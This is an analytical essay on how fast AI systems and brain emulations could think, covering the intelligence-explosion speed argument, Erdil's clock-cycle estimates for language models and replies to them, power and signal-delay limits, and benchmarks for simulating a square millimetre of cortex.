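2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the designers think 1,024 times faster than people, and the infinitely many doublings that remain take only another day and a half. Chalmers accepts that physical law would stop the process somewhere, but sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the limit.

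He takes a short version of the argument from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay about the singularity, the point at which such growth runs away. The argument drew objections that same year. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), a message to a mailing list about future technology, Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show why it should double every two years of the designers' own time. Eugene Leitl (1996), in a message under the same title, denied even that computing power was doubling every two years, writing that growth was already levelling off and that memory speed was hardly rising. Clock rates did not stall until eight years later, but memory did become one of the main limits.

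Yudkowsky soon stopped treating the argument as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. He expected other technologies and growing intelligence to overtake it.

The argument fails at the step from better hardware to faster designers. When a new generation of chips has twice as many cores at the same clock rate, its owners can run twice as many AI designers, but each thinks no faster than before. If the job is one long chain of reasoning, two years of work still takes two years. The series becomes 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which has no finite sum, and computing power keeps doubling at the old pace. The explosion happens only if twice as many designers can finish the job in half the time, which depends on how well research can be divided among many workers.

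Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's model relied on numbers of researchers from the start. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

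dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Both c and x start at 1, and c becomes infinite after a finite time. This takes about 11 years if each year's budget could buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, and about 21 years if it could buy a hundredth.

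These equations do not include clock rates. More and cheaper chips work as well as faster ones, and Solomonoff expected large parallel computers to be the least expensive way to match a brain. The explosion he predicted could therefore happen without rising clock speeds, provided that computing keeps getting cheaper and ten thousand machine researchers achieve as much as ten thousand human ones. He thought they would achieve far more, because parts of one large machine can share ideas in full detail while people have to put them into words. He claimed growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, rather than literally infinite growth.

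Both versions also assume that each improvement is about as hard as the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an economic analysis which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. At that rate, each doubling takes roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. Designers who become twice as fast with every doubling would more than offset this, and the four-year sum would lengthen to about 4.7 years.

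Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection, because a single stage that cannot speed up would stop the series from converging. Suppose each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, however fast the designers think. Even after design time has shrunk to almost nothing, each doubling would still take three months. Computers would become 16 times faster every year, but this is exponential growth, so their speed would never become infinite.

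Chip design since 2004 offers some evidence about whether stalled clock speeds hold back work that depends on computers. Engineers use the current generation of computers to simulate and check the next one. If those checks could only have run one step at a time, chip design should have slowed along with the clock. It kept going because engineers could spread the work over many machines. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, and doubts that progress would fall all the way back to its 1998 level. Faster tools help designers, but the designers' own thinking sets the pace for most of the job, and a faster mind would speed up that thinking.

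Progress can also accelerate without individual minds getting faster. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection of replies to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, includes the objection that human progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the brain's speed stayed the same.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, considers how a speed explosion would look to a society living entirely inside a computer and to people outside it. If the hardware doubles in speed, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so life inside seems to go at its usual pace. In the four-year series, the inhabitants would see computers improve at the familiar rate of one doubling every two years of their own time, without end. Only the physical world would look different to them, because it would seem to slow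 down and finally stand still. To people outside, the society's activity would become too fast to follow.

Three months in the chip factory would feel like 250 years to designers running 1,000 times faster than people. If hardware improves through more parallel units, the simulated society gains more inhabitants, but neither the designers nor the people outside the simulation see a change of pace.

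### Whether parallel hardware can make a mind faster

The stall has also led some people to doubt that machine learning will ever produce minds that think thousands of times faster than ours. They argue that the special advantage of a fast mind is quick serial thought, which clock rates won't provide. If clock speeds kept rising at their pace since 2004, the fastest chips of 2062 would run at about 16 gigahertz. Computing power for AI grows because companies buy more chips and put more multipliers on each, so later models should be larger or run in more copies, but should take as long over each step as earlier ones.

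Clock speeds have stalled, but a model's steps are much longer than clock cycles. Erdil estimated that a large language model on A100-class hardware took 20 milliseconds per forward pass, and an A100 goes through 28 million cycles in that time. Most of those cycles go to a very large number of multiplications and to moving data between memory, processors and machines. Better hardware and software can cut that time without raising the clock speed. Spreading one pass over more chips can also shorten it, until delays in passing data between the chips cancel the gain.

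Parallel hardware can also reduce the number of steps, as it does in the brain. A neural network can have wider layers and fewer of them, although nobody knows how few it can have before its quality drops. A model can also try many approaches at once and keep the best one, which gets a good answer sooner on problems that allow it.

None of this guarantees a thousandfold or millionfold speed-up. If each line of a proof depends on the one before it, the proof will still take as many steps as it has lines, and each step has a minimum time on a given chip. But at 28 million cycles per forward pass, today's models are far from that minimum.

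### Prospects for faster switches

Some transistors already work far faster than the clocks of commercial processors. In 2015, Mei and colleagues reported an amplifier made of indium phosphide transistors that worked at 1,000 gigahertz. A processor cannot run at the speed of its fastest transistor, because a signal has to pass through a chain of gates in every cycle, and because the heat from billions of transistors rises with the clock rate. To raise clock speeds, transistors made of a new material would therefore have to switch faster and with less energy, and manufacturers would have to be able to put billions of them on a chip.

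Better cooling allows higher clock speeds by removing more heat. Sutter mentioned that in 2004 Intel had samples running at higher speeds in its laboratories, with what he called "hideously impractical quantities of cooling equipment". Twenty years later, hobbyists using liquid helium had pushed Intel desktop chips just past 9 gigahertz. That is only about one and a half times the speed the same family of chips reaches in an ordinary computer, and such speeds are sustained only for moments.

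Superconducting circuits could allow faster clock speeds. At about 4 degrees above absolute zero, some metals lose all electrical resistance, and switches made from them can change state in around a picosecond while using very little energy. In 1999, Chen and colleagues demonstrated a superconducting circuit that stored a single bit and ran at 770 gigahertz. Whole superconducting processors are much slower. Ishida and colleagues (2020) built one that ran at 32 gigahertz, but it handled only four bits at a time, compared with 64 for an ordinary processor. Superconducting memory is also bulky, and removing one watt of heat at such low temperatures takes several hundred watts of refrigeration power. Snowcap Compute, a company founded to build superconducting chips for AI, raised 23 million dollars in 2025 and planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026.

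Hanson's estimate of a million-fold speed-up depends on building complete machines from switches like these. Much of the speed might be lost in the process, judging by the drop from 770 gigahertz for one element to 32 gigahertz for a very small processor.

Light can carry signals at still higher rates, but one beam does not easily switch another, so most optical computers convert their signals to electronic form, which limits their speed. *All-Optical Computing with Beyond 100-GHz Clock Rates* (Li, Parto and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that does its arithmetic and stores its results entirely in light, with a clock rate above 100 gigahertz. The network was used to classify noisy waveforms. To speed up a large language model, an optical machine would also need a way to store the model's billions of adjustable numbers and deliver them at the clock rate.

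## How many clock cycles a thought takes

Faster components make a faster mind only if each thought takes few steps and the hardware completes each step in few clock cycles. The brain provides some evidence about the number of steps, but evidence about the cycles has to come from chips, and it gives much less support to the idea that digital minds would be very fast.

### The hundred-step rule

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons take part. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in a 1982 paper that named connectionism, the modelling of minds as networks of simple units. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues,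 1987) called it the hundred-step rule and added that the best AI programs of the time took millions of steps on the same tasks and were far less general.

A neuron can fire very few spikes in a few milliseconds, which also limits its messages to other neurons to a few bits at most, so most of the brain's knowledge has to lie in the pattern of connections. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see with either of two corners in front. When the view flips, the viewer's judgements about many corners and distances flip together, in less than a second. Their model of the cube has 26 units and 138 links. Each unit stands for one judgement, strengthens the judgements that fit with it and suppresses the one that contradicts it. The units all influence one another at once, so the network can settle on one view without checking the possibilities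 one by one.

A hundred is an upper limit for such tasks, because the senses and muscles take up part of the half second. The engineer who replied to Erdil's essay considered a 300-millisecond reaction. A signal takes about 3.5 milliseconds to travel along the optic nerve and, by his estimate, 100 to reach a limb. That leaves just under 200 milliseconds, or fewer than 200 one-millisecond steps. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, allows 10 milliseconds per step, the time a brain area needs to add up a few spikes and send on the result. He counts between a dozen and a hundred steps in recognizing something, which takes from a tenth of a second to a second.

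The rule limits slower thinking less tightly. Someone who spends 30 seconds on a sum has time for about 6,000 steps of five milliseconds each. But the brain still takes at most a few hundred steps a second, or perhaps a thousand. A machine that needed a similar number of steps for the same thought would be vastly faster if each step took a nanosecond.

### Twenty million cycles for one token

Language models do not take each step in a nanosecond. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, published in January 2024, Erdil argued that a GPU completes no useful piece of work in a single clock cycle. His figures are for Nvidia's A100, a chip that was already several years old, running at 1.41 gigahertz:

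| Operation | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing data in the nearest cache | about 21 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| Reading or writing data in the next cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Any matrix multiplication, however small | about 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | about 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
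| One token, with 200 multiplications in a row | about 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

A matrix multiplication combines lists of numbers with a grid of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Even the smallest one takes thousands of cycles, because the chip has to set up the calculation and wait for data from its caches. A small multiplication also leaves most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle, and one large enough to keep them busy takes about 100 microseconds.

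Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and two sequential multiplications per layer. Each layer also has an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, but he assumed the chip runs it alongside the multiplications. Designers can build a model this way, which roughly halves the number of serial operations. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds.

Much of Erdil's 20 milliseconds comes from using the hardware efficiently. If each multiplication took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would produce more than 1,000 tokens a second. A large model's multiplications are too big to finish that quickly on one A100, so the owner would have to split each one across many chips and leave most of their capacity unused. The 20 milliseconds is therefore an estimate of how fast companies could sensibly run large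 models on the hardware of the time, rather than a physical limit.

Suppose a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, or about 375 words, which is faster than most people talk. Each token then takes 120 milliseconds, enough time for 12 intervals between spikes in a neuron that fires 100 times a second. A model that takes 20 milliseconds per token on a 1-gigahertz chip uses 20 million clock cycles per token. The chip's cycles are ten million times shorter than the neuron's intervals, but the model uses about 1.7 million times as many of them per token, so it is only six times faster than the person.

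In the same example, the model performs 200 matrix multiplications in a row while the person's neurons have time for 12 rounds of firing, so the model takes about 17 times as many steps. Each multiplication takes 100,000 clock cycles. The large estimates are therefore wrong by a factor of 17 about the number of steps, and by a factor of 100,000 in assuming that hardware works at the speed of its components. This split is rough because a matrix multiplication isn't equivalent to a round of neural firing, but the second error is so much larger that it would still account for most of the lost advantage under a better comparison.

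The factor of six is 120 milliseconds divided by 20 milliseconds, so it does not depend on the clock rate or the firing rate. Someone who thinks the brain's real step is a millisecond would count 120 steps per token and a gap of only a million between the two rates, but would still get six.

### Firing intervals are not thoughts either

A commenter called Max H replied to Erdil that the same objection applies to neurons as to chips. The interval between two spikes, 10 milliseconds to a second, is not the time the brain needs for any useful piece of thinking. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that people think at about 10 bits a second. In Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one thing from about a million, and a player needs a few seconds to think of it. At 10 bits a second, each bit takes 100 milliseconds, or ten intervals for a neuron that fires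 100 times a second.

Erdil agreed, and said this was a reason not to use the comparison at all. But neither a chip's short clock cycle nor the large number of cycles it needs per thought is enough to show whether a digital mind would be fast. The comparison requires converting both chip speed and the speed of human thought into a common unit, and the 500 tokens a minute in the example above is one attempt to do this for humans.

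Erdil preferred to compare total arithmetic. He estimated that a forward pass of a leading model took 10^11 to 10^12 operations, so a brain performing 10^15 operations a second would have enough computing capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

Max H has a good objection to this. A chip rated at a million operations a second can take in a million pairs of numbers and return a million results each second, but nobody can get 10^15 sums, or even 1,000 tokens, a second out of a brain. The figure is for the arithmetic that imitating the brain's internal activity might take, and a more efficient method might produce the same thoughts with much less. It also measures throughput, so we can infer little from it about delay.

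Erdil had a stronger argument about quality. Max H calculated that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, at least 100 times what an average programmer writes. He admitted that the models of early 2024 could produce little beyond routine code at that speed. Erdil replied that token speed means little without quality. GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call it the faster thinker on any task of some difficulty, because it reached a good answer sooner.

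### A circuit for every connection

Most of the 100,000 cycles per multiplication come from sharing hardware. A GPU has a few hundred thousand multipliers, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights, so the chip must fetch the weights from memory in batches and reuse the same multipliers for each batch. The engineer who replied to Erdil works on chips for running AI models, and he asked what would happen if every weight had its own multiplier.

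He assumed that GPT-3.5, his example, has 175 billion weights, as many as the earlier GPT-3. By his count, an Nvidia H100 has about 560,000 multipliers, so the machine would need 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. He cites a rumour that GPT-4 ran on groups of 128 H100s, and the machine would be about 2,400 times the size of one such group. It would probably need about twice as much silicon as he estimated, because he based his count on Nvidia's advertised speed, which includes operations that the chip skips when weights are zero. If each layer took one cycle of the H100's 1.755-gigahertz clock, and the equivalent step in a brain took half a millisecond to a millisecond, the machine would be one to two million times faster than a brain.

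When Erdil pressed him, the engineer gave a more careful version that allowed ten cycles per layer, one for the multiplications and nine for everything else. He modeled the 300-millisecond human reaction as a network of 187 layers, which would take 1,870 cycles. To finish a million times faster than a person, the machine would need a clock rate of at least 6 gigahertz, far above that of any GPU. At the H100's clock rate, 1,870 cycles take just over a microsecond, which is about 280,000 times faster than a person.

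Even ten cycles per layer is optimistic. Each number that a layer of GPT-3 passes on is a sum of more than 12,000 products. Even if circuits add these in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, the sum takes 14 rounds. But another commenter pointed out that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the size of the matrix, so a much larger model would need just a few more. He thought a million-fold speed-up of human-level thought was probably possible in the long run.

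His argument about serial depth is right, but each token still takes many cycles. If the multiplication and each of the 14 rounds of addition take four cycles, one matrix multiplication takes 60, and 200 of them take 12,000. At 1 gigahertz that is 12 microseconds per token, or 10,000 times faster than a person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute. Yudkowsky and Soares reached the same figure from neurons, although the four cycles are a guess, and so are their thousand operations. A million-fold speed-up would require a network with far fewer layers, or much faster switches.

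Erdil's main objection was that signals take time to cross a large machine. He imagined one with 10^15 multipliers, enough for a brain with a quadrillion connections. It would need nearly two billion times the area of an H100, or about two square kilometres of silicon. Light takes about three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so if a signal had to cross the whole machine in each cycle, the clock could run at no more than about 300 kilohertz. That is only 300 times the rate of a brain with a one-millisecond step, and round trips would lower the clock rate further.

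The engineer answered that nobody would build the machine as one chip with one clock. He would use some 10,000 chips, with a cluster for each layer and optical links between the clusters. Every chip could then keep its gigahertz clock, and a signal between distant chips would take more cycles to arrive. Erdil asked whether this would affect the time per token in much the same way, and for a brain-sized machine it largely would. If two square kilometres of silicon were divided into 187 layers, each layer would be about 100 metres across. A signal crossing all of them would travel nearly 20 kilometres, which takes about 90 microseconds at two thirds of the speed of light. The brain's 187 steps take 187 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most about 2,000 times faster, even if its circuits took no time.

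Distance adds little delay in a machine the size of GPT-3. Its 310 square metres of silicon divide into 100 layers, each less than two metres across. A signal gets through all of them in about a microsecond, while the arithmetic takes 12 microseconds. Stacking the chips would shorten the wires in either machine, if engineers could remove the heat.

The engineer pointed out that each of his multipliers could start on a new input in every cycle, but this would keep them all busy only if the machine served thousands of users at once. A single mind has to finish one token before it starts the next, so only one of its 100 layers would be working at any moment. He expected companies to keep building slower machines that share their circuits, because companies earn more that way from the same silicon and electricity.

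### How much faster the heat allows

Max H argued from power density instead. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. The brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Up to about 5 gigahertz, engineers can raise clock speed fairly directly by using more power. He concluded that if someone finds out how to run the brain's computations on silicon at all, they should soon be able to run them many orders of magnitude faster, because chips can work at 100,000 times the brain's power density.

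The 100,000 figure depends on the assumed thickness of the chip. Heat leaves through surfaces, so the comparison can also be made by area. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* puts the brain's heat output at 1,000 watts per square metre, or 0.1 watts per square centimetre, and the chip's output per unit of area is only 1,000 times that. Max H himself later gave 10,000 as a reasonable rough estimate.

More power also increases speed only if silicon uses about as little energy per operation as the brain does, and today's GPUs use more. Cannell estimates that a GPU needs about 300 watts for a throughput that the brain achieves on 10, and this leaves out most of the energy used to move data. A brain-sized network has about 10^15 bits of connection strengths. Reading them all once from memory chips three centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so a machine that did this 100 times a second, roughly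 the brain's pace, would draw 300 kilowatts. In the brain, the connection strengths stay in the synapses, and only the neurons' signals travel.

Cannell considers a chip built like a brain, in which each artificial synapse both stores its strength and does its own arithmetic. He estimates that it would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed of 1 kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. At 1 megahertz, a brain-sized machine would give off about as much heat per unit of area as a GPU does now, so with ordinary cooling it could run about 1,000 times faster than the brain. Max H's argument gives the same figure when the comparison is by area.

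Cannell calculates that at 1 gigahertz, the surface of such a machine would be far hotter than the sun's. But his formula is for an object that loses heat only by radiation, and engineers cool chips with moving air or liquid. They could also give the machine a thousand times the surface area by making it about 30 times as wide, perhaps three metres across. A signal would then cross it in about 15 nanoseconds, still some 65,000 times shorter than the brain's millisecond.

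Power density is a better guide than clock rate in one respect, because it accounts for the constraint that stopped clock rates from rising. But it leaves the hardest part as an assumption, since nobody has built a chip with the brain's energy efficiency and anything close to its number of connections.

### Whether thoughts could take fewer steps

The other way to speed up a mind is to use fewer clock cycles per thought, but Cannell doubts that the number can be reduced much. Neurons could not have become much faster without using more energy, so evolution favored brains that made good use of each step. He argues that brains are therefore extremely efficient per cycle. In *Brain Efficiency* he concludes that a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

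Cannell accepts that an artificial brain with a gigahertz clock could be about a million times faster than a biological one, but he claims that no cleverer design would do much better than that. He also claims that the fastest possible minds will have to be brain-like, because they too will have to think in very few steps.

His evidence is strongest for vision. Visual recognition takes a dozen to a hundred steps, so there is little to cut. Artificial networks trained on natural images also tend to develop first-layer features that resemble those in the brain's visual areas. Animals that recognised a predator a little sooner were more likely to survive, so evolution favoured faster recognition for hundreds of millions of years. He extends the conclusion to other kinds of thought on the grounds that the cortex uses the same general-purpose circuits throughout.

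That extension is doubtful. The circuits may be efficient even if the methods people run on them are not, and Cannell excludes learned methods from his claim, along with recent skills such as multiplying large numbers. A proof or a legal argument consists of learned methods. Each is a long series of quick recognitions, and although each recognition may be close to the minimum, the evidence from vision doesn't show that the series has to be as long as people make it.

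A digital mind could also waste steps. As a commenter on Erdil's essay pointed out, a machine whose basic operations are ten times faster than a neuron's can take ten times as many steps as a person and still finish at the same time. If it takes fewer than that, it could outpace a person who has a better method. The language model in the example above took so many extra steps that it lost nearly all of the speed advantage from its higher frequency.

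### Ten to a hundred times

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also replied to Erdil and defended a much smaller number. He agreed that dividing a gigahertz by 100 hertz is the wrong calculation, though he did not think it entirely irrelevant. He also thought it made little sense to compare the language models of early 2024 with people, since the two were doing different things at different speeds. He expected that AI, perhaps decades later, would think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

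Byrnes was thinking of whole jobs, such as founding a company. A founder has to learn some tax law, write a job advertisement, look through office listings, redesign the product after early complaints and decide what to do next. He expected one AI to do each of these at least as well as a good human founder and 10 to 100 times faster, except where it had to wait for other people. Erdil thought the claim as stated was too vague to be true or false. He said that if something like it did come true, the cause would be better software or more throughput, not the speed of the hardware's individual steps.

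Byrnes gave no derivation for his range, but reaching it would not require much faster hardware. Starting from a factor of six, a model needs to produce tokens less than twice as fast to reach ten, and about 17 times as fast to reach 100. Erdil's 100 microseconds per multiplication is 22 times the A100's minimum of 4.5, so hardware of that generation could already come close to the upper figure in principle, if its owner paid for many underused chips. It is less clear whether each token would accomplish as much as a person's. Another commenter judged that language models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people at the tasks both could do. He added that AIs that improve their answers by searching through many possibilities might become slower than people again on the hardest problems, as the old chess programs were.

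### Is the clock comparison fair shorthand?

The dispute came up again in autumn 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares included a version of the clock comparison in their book, allowing 1,000 transistor operations per spike. Some readers called the passage a serious error. Max Harms, an AI researcher (not the Max H who had replied to Erdil), asked on the forum LessWrong what exactly was wrong with it.

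One criticism was that a spike involves far more computation than the passage allows. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, each of which does at least one arithmetic operation when a signal arrives, and each arithmetic operation uses thousands of transistors. One commenter would not rule out billions of transistor operations per spike. Harms replied that the synapses work in parallel, and he saw no reason to think the serial part took more than 1,000 operations. Max H read the book's 1,000 operations as 1,000 clock cycles, with any number of transistors switching in each. A multiplication takes a chip around eight cycles, so 1,000 cycles are enough for dozens of multiplications in a row.

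Another commenter estimated that an H100 would need a millisecond, or about a million cycles, to compute one round of firing for 7,000 fully connected neurons. He represented their connections as a 7,000 by 7,000 grid of weights, but he mistakenly calculated the product of two such grids. One round of firing multiplies one grid by a single list of 7,000 signals, which is 7,000 times less work, so the arithmetic would take well under a microsecond. Fetching the 49 million weights from the H100's main memory would take much longer, roughly 30 microseconds, but the chip would still be more than 300 times faster than neurons with a 10-millisecond step.

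The corrected example supports both sides. The chip has ample time for the serial arithmetic, as Harms and Max H said, but it spends nearly all of that time waiting for data, a delay Harms himself had named as the passage's main omission. A critic who had called the argument plainly false withdrew the objection after reading Max H's explanation. Others still thought the passage misleading, because readers would take "modern hardware" to mean the AI systems that companies actually run, for which a factor of 10,000 is obviously wrong. The comparison is fair as shorthand for what transistors would permit in a machine designed for speed, but as a description of existing AI it is off by a factor of more than a thousand if Erdil's estimate of 20 milliseconds per token is about right.

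Harms also doubted that a mind with faster parts would finish each thought sooner. People think for longer when they don't have to answer quickly, and he expected machines to do the same. A digital mind that could finish a thought 10,000 times faster than a person might still take a second over it when nothing was urgent, using the extra steps to think more deeply.

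## How fast a brain emulation could run

The frequency argument is strongest for a whole brain emulation, because the brain determines how many serial steps a thought takes, whereas for other kinds of digital mind that number is a guess. The emulation's speed then depends on how quickly hardware can complete each step. Neuroscientists have spent years trying to simulate small pieces of cortex as fast as possible, and they have measured what slows the simulations down.

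### One time step after another

Most simulators advance in short steps of simulated time, often 0.1 milliseconds, because spikes take about that long to cross the shortest connections between neighbouring neurons. In each step, every processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and sends messages listing the ones that fired to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. Those processors look up the connections of each neuron that fired and add the connection strengths to the receiving neurons' inputs, timed to take effect when the spike would arrive in a real brain. The next step can't begin until the messages have arrived, since they may change what a neuron does next.

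One simulated second therefore takes 10,000 steps in a row, however many processors share the work. The highest possible speed is:

speed relative to real time = simulated time per step ÷ time the machine takes for one update and exchange

A 0.1-millisecond step allows at most 100 times real time if the update and exchange take 1 microsecond, and at most 10 times if they take 10 microseconds. Both times are realistic. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, put supercomputer network delay at 0.5 microseconds for modern equipment and 5 for older equipment. On a GPU, starting a piece of work takes at least 2.5 microseconds. One leading simulator does this four times per step, so it can't go much beyond ten times real time even if the arithmetic takes no time.

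The number of steps depends on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford, listed the main possibilities. The last column below applies the formula to their numbers:

| What the emulation has to track | Steps per simulated second | Operations per second for real time | Highest speed at 1 microsecond per step |
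|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and connection strengths | 1,000 | 10^18 | 1,000 times real time |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 100 times |
| Where protein complexes are in the cell | 1 million | 10^30 | real time |
| Single molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | a billionth of real time |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating its electrical activity is enough. If an emulation had to track protein complexes, a machine that took a microsecond to compute each step could barely keep up with a person, no matter how many processors it had.

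A simulator could also jump straight from one spike to the next, but this saves little in a brain. A neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the roadmap rates the two methods as about equally fast.

An emulation would have more time to pass spikes over longer connections. Spikes take a median of about 10 milliseconds to travel between regions of the human cortex. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would have to pass spikes between neighbouring neurons within 1 microsecond, but it could take 100 microseconds to pass them between regions. Engineers who kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip could therefore use much slower links between distant parts of the machine.

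### The race to simulate a square millimetre

The best measurements come from a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and its wiring follows data from rats and cats. The neurons are very simple. Each adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. When neuroscientists introduced the model in 2014, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second. It became a standard benchmark, and research groups began competing to run it faster:

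| Year | Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Time per 0.1-millisecond step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 2,000 microseconds |
| 2018 | 12 supercomputer nodes | 0.4 | 250 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 0.5 | 180 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, reorganised | 1 | 100 |
| 2021 | Two conventional server nodes | 1.9 | 53 |
| 2022 | IBM cluster of several hundred FPGAs | 4 | 25 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 27 |
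| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20.4 | 4.9 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore AI chips | 22.7 | 4.4 |

Engineers at Manchester built SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small, low-power processors, to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) explains that shorter steps meant slowing the simulation down. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, divided the work differently among the same kind of chips and simulated ten seconds of cortical activity in ten seconds. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, then ran a simulation faster than real time on a conventional computer.

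The next big jump came from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, linked 35 of them and exceeded 20 times real time. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, hold the current record with four AI chips made by Graphcore, which simulate a day of the model's activity in about an hour. Each chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own fast memory.

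The record has improved about 40-fold since 2018, while clock rates have hardly risen. But none of these runs let the synapses change. An emulation that could not form memories would be a poor copy of a person. Simulating learning adds work to every step, so the same hardware would run a learning brain more slowly.

### Clock rate or communication

Comparing the two fastest systems suggests that clock rate is not the main limit on speed. The FPGAs in neuroAIx run at 189 megahertz, about a tenth of the Graphcore chips' 1.85 gigahertz, yet neuroAIx is only 10% slower. It needs about 930 clock cycles per step, while the Graphcore chips need about 8,000. If the Graphcore chips could finish a step in a single cycle, they would run 185,000 times faster than real time.

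Kauth and colleagues measured how long each step takes. Updating all the neurons on a full board takes about 1.5 microseconds. Sending one message to the next board takes 0.8 microseconds, and keeping 25 boards synchronized takes 2.1 microseconds, even when no neuron fires. Fetching a spike's list of connections from external memory takes nearly another microsecond, although some of these steps overlap.

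On the Graphcore chips, updating the neurons takes the least time and delivering the spikes takes the most. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that an average thread (one of six streams of work on each core) has fewer than three active synapses to process per step. The busiest has about 18, and all the others have to wait for it. A faster clock would shorten spike delivery, because the data is in the core's own memory, only six cycles away. When the researchers doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time, because communication added more time than the extra cores saved.

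Brain emulations are hard to divide among processors. Each neuron in the model sends its spikes to almost 3,900 others, far more connections per element than in most other computing tasks. *NeuroRing* (2026), which proposes connecting FPGAs in a ring, notes that this makes distributing spikes a major design concern.

Senk and colleagues think specialised digital hardware made with newer manufacturing methods could reach 100 times real time, provided communication is fast enough. That would be very useful for neuroscience, but it is still only a thousandth of the speed that one simulation step per clock cycle would give.

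### A circuit for every neuron

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit instead of simulating it in time steps. The circuit's voltage follows the same kind of equation as a cell membrane's but changes much faster. All the circuits run at once, so a processor doesn't have to update the neurons in turn. The version built on a whole silicon wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, and the newer BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than they do.

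These speeds apply to small networks. According to Senk and colleagues, only a scaled-down version of the square-millimetre model fits on the wafer. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so the full model would need more than 2,000 chips. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, 270,000 times as many as the model, so at the same ratio it would need more than 500 million chips.

Signal delay would also limit how far apart engineers could put the circuits. At 10,000 times real time, a spike that takes 0.1 milliseconds in the brain has to arrive within 10 nanoseconds. At two thirds of the speed of light, a signal covers two metres in that time. Spikes that take 10 milliseconds to travel between brain regions could cover 200 metres. A machine the size of a large building could meet both limits if engineers kept the circuits for neighbouring neurons close together, so distance alone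 doesn't rule out 10,000 times human speed. Building enough circuits and making them imitate real neurons closely enough is much harder.

### Why large networks run slowly

Kauth and colleagues also ran a version of the model with 77 neurons. It reached 124 times real time on a single board, because no message had to leave the board, and 34 times on all 35 boards. The full model, with a thousand times as many neurons, reached 20 times real time on the 35 boards, so spreading the neurons over many boards slowed the simulation more than adding neurons did.

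A larger network has to be spread across several chips because its connections don't fit in one chip's memory. Four Graphcore chips together have just enough memory for one square millimetre of cortex. External memory holds far more but takes longer to read.

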